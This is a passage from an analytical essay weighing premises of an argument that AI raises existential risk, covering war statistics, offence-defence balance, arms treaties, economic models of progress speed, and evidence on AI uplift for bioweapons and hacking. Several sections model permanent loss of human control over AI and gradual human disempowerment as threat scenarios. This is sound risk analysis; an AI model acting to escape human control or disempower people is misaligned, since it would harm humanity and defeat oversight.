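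Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Wars that killed more than five million people came on average 93 years apart. If such wars occur at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of going sixty years without one. Cirillo's later passage on war in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes an earlier writer who was sure that wars were becoming rarer. That writer had seen nearly forty years of peace, but new hostilities had just begun.

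Not everyone accepts this. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites several studies that found a change in the size of wars around 1950, and one that also suggested a change in 1965. *Pi-Change* (2026) applies a newer method to two centuries of combat deaths, and the periods it identifies support the idea of a long peace. But the algorithm was set up in advance to treat breaks in 1914 and 1939 as likely, so the result isn't entirely independent. Clauset doesn't rule out a change, but argues that any change can't have been dramatic.

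Because of this uncertainty, critics of premise 3 can't yet cite the long peace as proof that humanity has become more powerful without becoming more dangerous. Defenders can't claim that growing power has made wars worse either, because in Clauset's data the number and size of wars stayed roughly constant while weapons improved enormously. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery". In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the largest share of the world's population to die in any war was about 19%, during the wars around China's Three Kingdoms period in the second and third centuries, long before guns.

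Greater power has made the worst possible outcome worse, though. Cirillo and Taleb write that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere, with weapons able to kill everyone. Whether or not present arsenals could do that, the most harm a war could do is much greater than it was. Existential risk depends on that maximum, and average harm is a poor guide to it.

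Nuclear weapons may even have made war between great powers less likely, because their owners fear retaliation. Suppose that without them, such a war would have had a 2% chance of breaking out each year, but no chance of ending humanity. Suppose that with them, the annual chance is 0.2%, but one such war in a thousand would end humanity. The weapons have then prevented nine wars out of ten and may have saved many lives, yet they have raised war's contribution to the hazard rate from zero to 1 in 500,000 a year. So even if Pinker is right about the past, premise 3 could still be true.

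### Attack and defence

How much harm a new power does also depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. The offence-defence balance is the relative cost of attacking and defending. If attackers must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar spent on defence, defenders have the advantage. People often ask which side a particular invention favours. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe instead ask what happens when both sides get more of everything, and argue that this growth can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

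When two neighboring countries both have tiny armies, the defender can't watch the whole border, and an invader can walk through a gap. If both armies grow a hundredfold, the defender can eventually cover the border without leaving gaps.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose that a program has 50 security flaws and that an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equal skill. Each finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs whatever the defender finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

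expected usable flaws = 50 × p × (1 − p)

When both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 4.5 of them on average. When both find half, the number rises to 12.5. It falls back to 4.5 when both find 90%, and to 0.5 when both find 99%. As both sides' tools improve, the program therefore becomes less safe at first and then safer. This assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that repairs are immediate, which is optimistic for real software.

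The outcome also depends on how many successful attacks the defender can survive. If a single usable flaw is enough for disaster, then when both sides find 90% of the flaws, there is still a 99% chance that the attacker finds at least one the defender missed. When both find 99%, the chance is 39%. A bank can survive the occasional theft, so it benefits from better flaw-finding much sooner than a system that must never fail.

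Missile defence lacks even this eventual advantage, because there is no fixed set of gaps to close. A shield that stops 95% of warheads lets five through if the enemy fires 100, and fifty if the enemy fires 1,000. Even if the defender builds ten times as many interceptors to keep stopping 95%, ten times as many cities will be hit. When both sides' resources grow, defence benefits if there are a limited number of openings to close and a few failures are tolerable, but neither is true of nuclear weapons.

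### Coordination

Flint replied to the critic that danger depends on how well humanity coordinates as well as on its power. Coordination is the ability of people with conflicting interests to agree on a course that is better for all of them, and to keep to it even when each could gain by breaking the agreement. Without some way to judge coordination, this reply can explain any outcome, because we can say that people coordinated poorly whenever a technology turns out badly and well enough whenever it turns out well. We can judge coordination better by looking at which past agreements people kept.

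The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, has been a great success. Governments signed it in 1987, only thirteen years after chemists identified the danger from CFCs, and every country eventually joined. They have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. It helped that few companies made CFCs, substitutes were available, and rich countries paid part of poorer countries' costs. Cheating was also hard. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was releasing a banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

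Attempts to limit nuclear weapons have had mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Most countries instead signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But the countries that worked hard to stop others from getting nuclear weapons were far less willing to limit their own. An American proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

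Biological weapons show how badly an agreement can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them completely but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

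In these cases, people coordinated best when they could easily do without the dangerous technology and easily catch anyone who cheated. CFCs leave traces in the air all over the world, and bomb programmes need large plants to produce their fuel. Cheating is harder to catch with biological weapons, because a weapons laboratory can resemble a vaccine factory. Coordination on climate change has been difficult even though everyone can measure carbon dioxide, because fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. Annual emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992.

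The Sverdlovsk leak also helps separate the effects of power from those of coordination. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak ended near the laboratory. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which spreads easily. If smallpox had escaped and reached a population without immunity, the same secrecy and the same broken treaty could have led to a disaster on several continents. The damage would have been far greater because the weapon was more powerful, not because coordination was worse. This supports a limited form of premise 3, in which power increases the harm from whatever failures of coordination happen anyway.

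### What wisdom would have to mean

The wisdom that Sagan and Ord think humanity lacks is broader than coordination. Thorstad complains in *High risk, low reward* that their account is "thin on details". Neither says much about what it would mean for humanity to become wise, why it should happen soon, or how it would reduce the danger.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with some of the virtues that Ord hopes humanity will develop. One is unity. A country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to care about a twentieth of the harm from a global disaster. If it became part of a world government that cared about all of the harm, preventing the disaster would become at most twenty times as important. Thorstad thinks this gain is worth having but far too small to make humanity safe for millions of years. Another virtue is patience, but voters would probably reject a government much more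 patient than they are.

Thorstad criticises the hope that wisdom will soon catch up with power and make existential risk very low. That hope is a claim about the future, so refuting it would not refute premise 3. If anything, Thorstad's argument counts against optimism. Thorstad notes that if new technologies made the present dangerous, still more powerful ones may make the future worse unless something else changes.

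The criticism does weaken one explanation of premise 3, that risk rose because power grew faster than wisdom. Nobody can check this until somebody says how to recognise wisdom other than by the absence of disasters. Coordination is also hard to measure, though less so. We can observe whether countries keep a treaty, but no one has combined such observations into a measure that could be compared with the growth of power over ten thousand years, or even over the past hundred.

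### When power brings danger

The record doesn't support premise 3 as a general rule. Armies became vastly more destructive while daily casualty rates fell, and an industry that was damaging the ozone layer switched to other chemicals. But in both cases people had time to respond, and the harm was never great enough to prevent them from doing so. The generals of 1914 made terrible mistakes, but their successors could still change tactics. The CFCs already released did lasting damage, but the ozone layer can recover.

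Premise 3 is more defensible as a conditional. More power brings more existential risk when people adapt more slowly than the harm arrives, or when a single failure would be final. In the first case, even a good remedy comes too late. In the second, people can't learn from the failure, so they have to succeed every time, as the officers who recognised the false alarm of 1979 did. Neither condition follows from a technology's power alone, so anyone who wants to apply the history of weapons to a new technology has to show that at least one of them holds.

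## Whether the speed of progress adds to the danger

Premise 4 of Flint's argument is that *quick* gains in human power raise existential risk by default. However, the historical evidence for this is mostly about how much power people have rather than how fast they gained it. Physicists built the atomic bomb in about three years, but nuclear arsenals would be just as dangerous today if the work had taken fifty. Human power has also grown faster as it has grown larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of speed from those of the amount of power using the historical record.

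### Sudden power

Flint's main argument about speed, in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, is an analogy to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth, social influence and the ability to remake the physical world at will. With a typical teenager, this would end badly for the teenager and for others. It might go well if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser, or if it came with a wise genie that knew the teenager's best interests and would not act against them.

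The analogy is persuasive because teenagers usually grow wiser if we wait, though it is much less clear that humanity does. The analogy also depends on waiting being safe, but a teenager who needs money to cure a serious illness has good reason to want it at once.

Another argument is that people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to the stopping distance of a car. The car keeps moving while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not prevent a crash. AI might act faster than the people it replaces, improve faster than earlier technologies did, produce other inventions such as weapons faster, or change society faster. These kinds of speed need different remedies. A law that delayed new AI models would give people more time to prepare for them, but a model released after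 ten years of testing could still act too fast for anyone to supervise.

AI Impacts also lists objections. AI may speed up the detection of dangers as well as their arrival, and it is unclear how much deliberate steering has ever helped civilisation survive. The argument would also justify worrying about many other technologies.

Armies usually needed about twenty years to absorb a new weapon, which gives some idea of how long adjustment takes. Suppose that every powerful technology is dangerous for its first twenty years and safe afterwards. If a new one arrives every forty years, people spend half the time adjusting to one. If one arrives every ten years, they are always adjusting to two at once, and the average hazard rate is four times as high. But each technology still brings twenty dangerous years, so a given list of inventions brings the same total danger at either speed. Speed adds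 to the total only if people adjust more slowly when they face two technologies at once, or if the dangers make each other worse. Both are plausible, because the same governments and experts would have to handle the two technologies.

### Time spent in danger

Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk lasts as long as a level of technology does, like the danger of living with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, like the danger that an untried device will go disastrously wrong when first switched on. If invention stopped for a thousand years, state risk would keep accumulating while transition risk would stop.

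The simplest model in the 2024 version of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner contains only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, A, and the time people spend near any level is inversely proportional to the speed at which they pass through it. They can therefore add up the danger level by level instead of year by year:

area under the hazard curve = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA

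Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A. Suppose a safe level of technology is 100 years away at the present speed, and the hazard rate until then is 0.1% a year. The area is then 0.1 and total future risk is 9.5%, as in the earlier worked example. At double speed, the hazard rate at each level is unchanged, but reaching safety takes only 50 years, so the area is 0.05 and the risk is 4.9%.

The same is true if the levels just ahead are more dangerous than the current one. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the first half of the journey and 0.3% for the second. Total future risk is then 18.1% at the current speed and 9.5% at double speed, even though the more dangerous half begins 25 years sooner. In this model, premise 4 holds for the hazard rate but not for total future risk.

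Stopping progress is the worst choice in the model, because a hazard rate that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster. However, catastrophe could take a very long time to arrive. Excluding AI and the other dangers that are mostly still to come, Ord estimates the risk at about 1 in 300 per century, and a world frozen at that level would last about 30,000 years on average.

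If no safe level lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed, but speed can affect when it happens. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.001 percentage points every year, forever. Humanity then lasts about 400 years on average. If progress is twice as fast and the hazard rate therefore rises twice as fast, the average is about 280 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would prefer slower progress.

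In an intermediate case, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly for anyone to survive forever. If the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology and technology grows linearly, the area under the hazard curve is infinite. If technology grows with the square of time, the area is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. A permanent speed-up can therefore make survival possible, but a temporary one can't.

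### Danger from the change itself

Transition risk can reverse these results. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, developing new technology is like playing Russian roulette, with the same risk at each pull of the trigger. Ten pulls are equally dangerous whether they take one year or ten, so speed makes no difference unless people stop developing the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the transition hazard proportional to speed raised to some power ζ. Because higher speed also means less time at each level of technology, the total transition risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Speed therefore has no effect when ζ = 1, as in Jones's model, while doubling the speed doubles the total transition risk when ζ = 2.

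To combine the two kinds of risk, let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. Take the state risk from the first example and add some transition risk with ζ = 2:

area under the hazard curve = 0.10/v + 0.025v

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total area | Total future risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 | 19.1% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 11.8% |
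| 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 11.8% |

The safest speed is twice today's, where the two kinds of risk are equal. Going four times as fast as today is no safer than staying at today's speed, and going even faster is more dangerous.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high." Below that rate, they write, faster progress brings both higher consumption and lower total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, quotes a passage in which they allow that transition risk can put an upper limit on the safest rate, though the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The newsletter goes further and tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," which would be bad advice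 at a speed of 4.

Whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast depends on the sizes of the two risks, and the state risk of 0.1% a year is open to doubt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same figure for today's hazard rate in their 2024 simulation, citing a 2007 review by the economist Nicholas Stern. It is about thirty times Ord's estimate of 1 in 300 per century. With Ord's estimate and the same transition risk, the safest speed would be about 0.37 times today's. Adding his estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 per century, raises it to about 1.2 times today's. So even if we knew the transition risk, we would need to know how dangerous engineered pandemics are before we could say whether to speed up or slow down, and informed estimates of that danger differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

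There are good reasons to think ζ is above 1 for some technologies. If people develop ten risky technologies one at a time, a mishap with the first can make them more careful with the other nine. If they develop all ten at once, the mishap comes too late for that. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies how a regulator should limit the growth of a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Slower growth gives people time to learn whether it is harmful, and to write laws or develop remedies such as vaccines. The paper allows that harms may be harder to remedy once a technology is widely used, which is another reason to learn early. But nobody has measured ζ for any real technology, and it probably varies widely between technologies.

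### The time of perils

The case for speed also depends on whether there is a safe level to reach. Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some would limit what they did and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others would perish. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses "time of perils" for the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for some centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

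The length of the dangerous period strongly affects humanity's chance of surviving it. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, 33% of surviving five, and 11% of surviving ten. If doubling the speed of progress cut a five-century period to two and a half, the chance of surviving it would rise from 33% to 57%. But faster progress helps only if the danger drops afterwards.

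Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people become willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Economists have described a similar pattern, called an environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and later falls as its richer citizens demand cleaner air.

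In the 2024 model, a planner chooses what share x of potential consumption people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

With x fixed, better technology always raises the hazard rate. But the model assumes that β is greater than α, so the hazard rate would fall if people kept their consumption constant and gave up all further gains for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate climbs. Later the planner cuts x, and whether humanity can survive forever depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and the planner sacrifices enough consumption for the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to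 give humanity a chance of surviving forever. At 1 or below, catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that γ is above 1, and they use 1.5.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. Total future risk is about 35%, and a sudden leap of ten years' progress would reduce it by 0.7 percentage points. These results illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they show how much consumption people in the model give up for safety. With these settings, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, while the share of potential output that people consume falls by about 1.2% a year. After a century at that rate, they would be consuming 70% less than if they had kept the share constant. By comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100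 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this figure probably greatly understates the real sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has several doubts about it, which concern an earlier model that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, a larger economy in that model faces more danger each year, but faster growth can still be safer because people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger. That suits climate change, but the danger of bioterrorism depends on what people know how to do with pathogens, not on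 how much they consume.

Another objection is that money and research can't always provide safety. Extra workers with today's tools could stockpile food, but they could not stop a large asteroid. That would take new deflection technology, which somebody might use to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Even where money and research can provide safety, countries may spend too little on it, because each would pay the full cost of its own precautions while most of the benefit would go to foreigners and to people not yet born.

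Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model is "robust to this criticism." They have a good case on the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly, but not on the second, because assuming that β is greater than α rules out a world in which safety can't keep up. They concede much of the third. Their policy results assume that the planner makes the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual governments fall far short of this. The assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because the planner need not care much about the distant future, but it still involves a single planner, when the world has nearly 200 governments.

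Thorstad's more basic challenge is that the usual explanation of today's danger also implies greater danger later. Flint's argument, on the other side of the debate, has the same problem. If premise 4 were a law that held for all future gains in power, the hazard rate would keep rising, catastrophe would be certain, and slowing down could only postpone it. Anyone who hopes that a slower approach to AI would improve humanity's chances of lasting must therefore expect the law to stop holding at some point. Advocates of speed must expect this too, because they want to reach that point sooner. Both sides think safety is possible, but they disagree about whether it comes from further progress or from time spent preparing.

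### When only AI speeds up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed applies to a perfectly even acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up equally. In an example of uneven acceleration from their 2024 paper, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and cut the hazard rate in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the area under the hazard curve is 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5 but the safety measures don't speed up, the area is infinite and the chance is zero.

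Faster progress in AI alone would be uneven in this way. AI might speed up research on vaccines but not their manufacture, and treaties and court cases could take as long as before. AI would also have to speed up safety research at least as much as it sped up capability research, which is possible but not automatic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, so that the only choice is how fast to go. An AI company can also choose a direction, by moving computing power from capability research to safety research.

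Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives AI both kinds of hazard in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × exp(−S)

In Gan's model, the step hazard (Gan's name for transition risk) is proportional to speed, as in Jones's model, so going slower does not reduce the total danger from the steps, and it prolongs the state hazard. Going slower helps mainly by giving researchers more time to build up the stock of safety knowledge, S, which grows in the model with calendar time and with the *share* of computing power devoted to safety, not with the total amount.

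Gan's scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which takes 18 months at full speed. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period, split equally between state and step hazard. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. Gan also cites much lower figures. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10%.

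On these assumptions, slowing down can help or hurt. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems. Slowing down can help if a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure Gan fitted to another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. A twelve-month pause at the start then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, provided the company moves its computing power from capability research to safety during the pause. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the existing AI is already very dangerous and little development remains to be made safer.

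Even if nobody learns anything about safety, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company passes through the most dangerous levels faster afterwards. This result depends on the step hazard being only proportional to speed. If the hazard rose more steeply, rushing to catch up could be more dangerous than never having paused.

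Slowing down one company or country also doesn't slow down the world. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a scenario in which a rival country starts six months behind and keeps racing. Some rules that make the leading country's AI safer then increase the danger to the world, because the rival catches up just when AI has become most capable.

Ord's estimates, which are separate from the model, give a rough idea of how much existential risk a delay would add. Counting engineered pandemics but leaving out AI and his vaguer categories, they imply a risk of about 3.7% per century, so ten more years without powerful AI would add at most about 0.4 percentage points of risk that AI might have helped to remove. Ord puts the risk from AI itself at 10%. A ten-year delay would therefore not raise total existential risk if people used the time to cut the risk from AI by a twenty-fifth,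 to 9.6%. That reduction seems easy to achieve, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

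## Whether AI brings a new kind of power

Gan's models and Ord's 10% estimate both assume that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The critic who commented on Flint's post would not assume this, and wanted a defender to show directly that current progress could reach a qualitatively new kind of power. Premise 5, that AI will quickly increase human power, doesn't show this, because railways and container ships also quickly increased human power and could not have ended humanity.

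Four tests would help to decide whether AI is different:

1. Could AI give anyone, including an AI system itself, the power to kill everyone or to disempower humanity permanently?
2. Could it put that power in many more hands?
3. Can AI systems act on the world without human parts?
4. Can people improve every part of an AI system by trial and error, including the part that thinks?

The critic demands a new kind of outcome, and killing or permanently disempowering everyone would be one. Wider access, independence from people and openness to improvement could make that outcome more likely or harder to prevent, though they are not outcomes themselves. The questions about human parts and trial and error come from Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*.

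### Fission, a weapon foreseen from its mechanism

In the 1930s a few physicists met a demand much like the critic's. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way to do it. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can easily enter an atom's nucleus. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could strike two more nuclei, which would release four, and so on.

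Szilard patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would work, and his experiments with several failed. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Within months, physicists in New York and Paris had shown that each split released more than one new neutron. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was conceivable.

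The argument depended on one number. Let k be the average number of neutrons from each split nucleus that go on to split another:

nuclei split in round n = k^n

If k is 2, about 80 rounds will split nearly every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, in less than a millionth of a second. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and each starting neutron splits only 1/(1 − k) nuclei in total, which is two when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.99. Raising k from just below 1 to just above it therefore turns a piece of metal that can't explode into one that can.

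Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb's power from the trend in explosives. The energy in a kilogram of explosive had roughly doubled since gunpowder, whereas a kilogram of fully split uranium releases as much energy as nearly 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the American armed forces, said as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but his expertise was in chemical explosives.

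Trends can also lead people to overestimate future progress. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and thought in general. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

Proposing a mechanism doesn't guarantee that a predicted power is real. Teller had one in mind when he worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but other physicists checked his reasoning and found it wrong. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction held up because k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, turned out to be large enough. The fission case therefore suggests that anyone arguing that AI brings a new kind of power should look for a mechanism with parts that sceptics can measure.

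Nielsen gives three reasons why it is harder to describe in detail how AI could cause a catastrophe. If people can describe a route to catastrophe, nobody needs a superhuman machine to discover it. A very convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster. And people who know of a plausible route are reluctant to publish it. These are good reasons not to expect a complete account, but they would apply equally well if AI were harmless, so the lack of one isn't evidence of danger.

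### Power over everyone's future

No experiment can directly show that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, so anyone arguing that it could has to explain how. AI might, for example, help someone make a pathogen far worse than any natural disease. That would make an existing danger more likely, because a group of expert biologists might eventually make such a pathogen without AI.

An irreversible loss of human influence would be more clearly new. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot by machines. Economies and governments serve us tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies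 has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop.

Past governments have seized property, revoked rights and murdered their own people. But they still depended on people, so a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end this dependence. If they are right, that would be qualitatively new, because no earlier technology has let a state do without its population.

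One measurable part of this mechanism is the share of national income that goes to labour, and a steep and lasting fall in it would be a warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has been about 60% in the United States for over a century. It hardly moved while electricity, cars and computers changed nearly every job, which supports their view that earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks without replacing people altogether.

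Even a steep fall wouldn't prove that people had lost control, because they could live on investments or government payments and still vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic weakness to undermine political power, but voters who saw this coming might act before they lost that power. Economic weakness undermining political power is the sort of mechanism the critic asked for, and it doesn't rely on Flint's historical trend. But nobody has measured anything in it that corresponds to k, so the claim that it would lead to permanent disempowerment is still a forecast.

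### Power in more hands

Nielsen worries that science will one day produce a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage at little cost. He thinks AI would probably bring that day closer, even if it always obeyed its users, because some users might belong to a doomsday cult.

The number of people who hold a power matters because each of them is another chance for something to go wrong. If n people or governments can cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent probability e of doing so in a given year:

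annual risk = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If nine governments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of using a weapon in a given year, the annual risk that at least one of them uses it is 0.09%. That risk rises to 9.5% if a million individuals have the weapon instead, even though each is a thousand times less likely to use it. These numbers are invented, but they show why wide access to a weapon could be dangerous even if almost everyone is harmless.

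*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the concern, which Ord also raised, that language models could teach malicious people how to make biological weapons. The best public test so far is a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the usual safety filters switched off, and the other half could use only the internet. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

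Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

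The result offers only limited reassurance because so few people finished. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and so a 64% chance of finding no statistically significant difference. If AI made no difference, the chance of finding none would be about 95%. On its own, the result should therefore make a doubling only about a third less likely relative to no effect. It is stronger evidence against a tripling, which the trial would have had a 73% chance of detecting.

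The trial shows how unreliable forecasts in this field can be. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of AI users and 12% of the others would finish. The trial measured success only among people who had agreed to try, but AI might also increase the number who try. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because models and users are both improving. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are better at recognising a wrong answer.

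In computer security, the evidence that AI spreads power is much stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of software flaws. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could fix their systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

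It is harder to say whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one large organisations in May was 262% above their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free use, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that security specialists were fairly calm a month after the announcement.

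Restricting one model limited access to its hacking abilities only briefly. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen noticeably since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

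The attackers used old methods. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that look for exposed systems and try lists of weak passwords, exploiting weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, had already warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because it makes old weaknesses much easier to find. He also forecasts AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

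By late 2026, AI had given more people a familiar kind of power. Breaking into a company with a weak password can do great harm, but it can't end humanity. The evidence shows that AI can spread a dangerous ability within months. That speed would matter enormously if the ability were a recipe for ruin, but the evidence doesn't show that AI has produced one.

### Systems without human parts

Flint sets a high standard for saying that a system has no human parts. Google's search engine answers each query without anyone's help, but people maintain its software, data centres, power stations and cables. Without them it would stop working, so Flint counts them as parts of the system. No AI in 2026 comes close to meeting this standard, because every AI depends on electricity grids and chip factories that people run.

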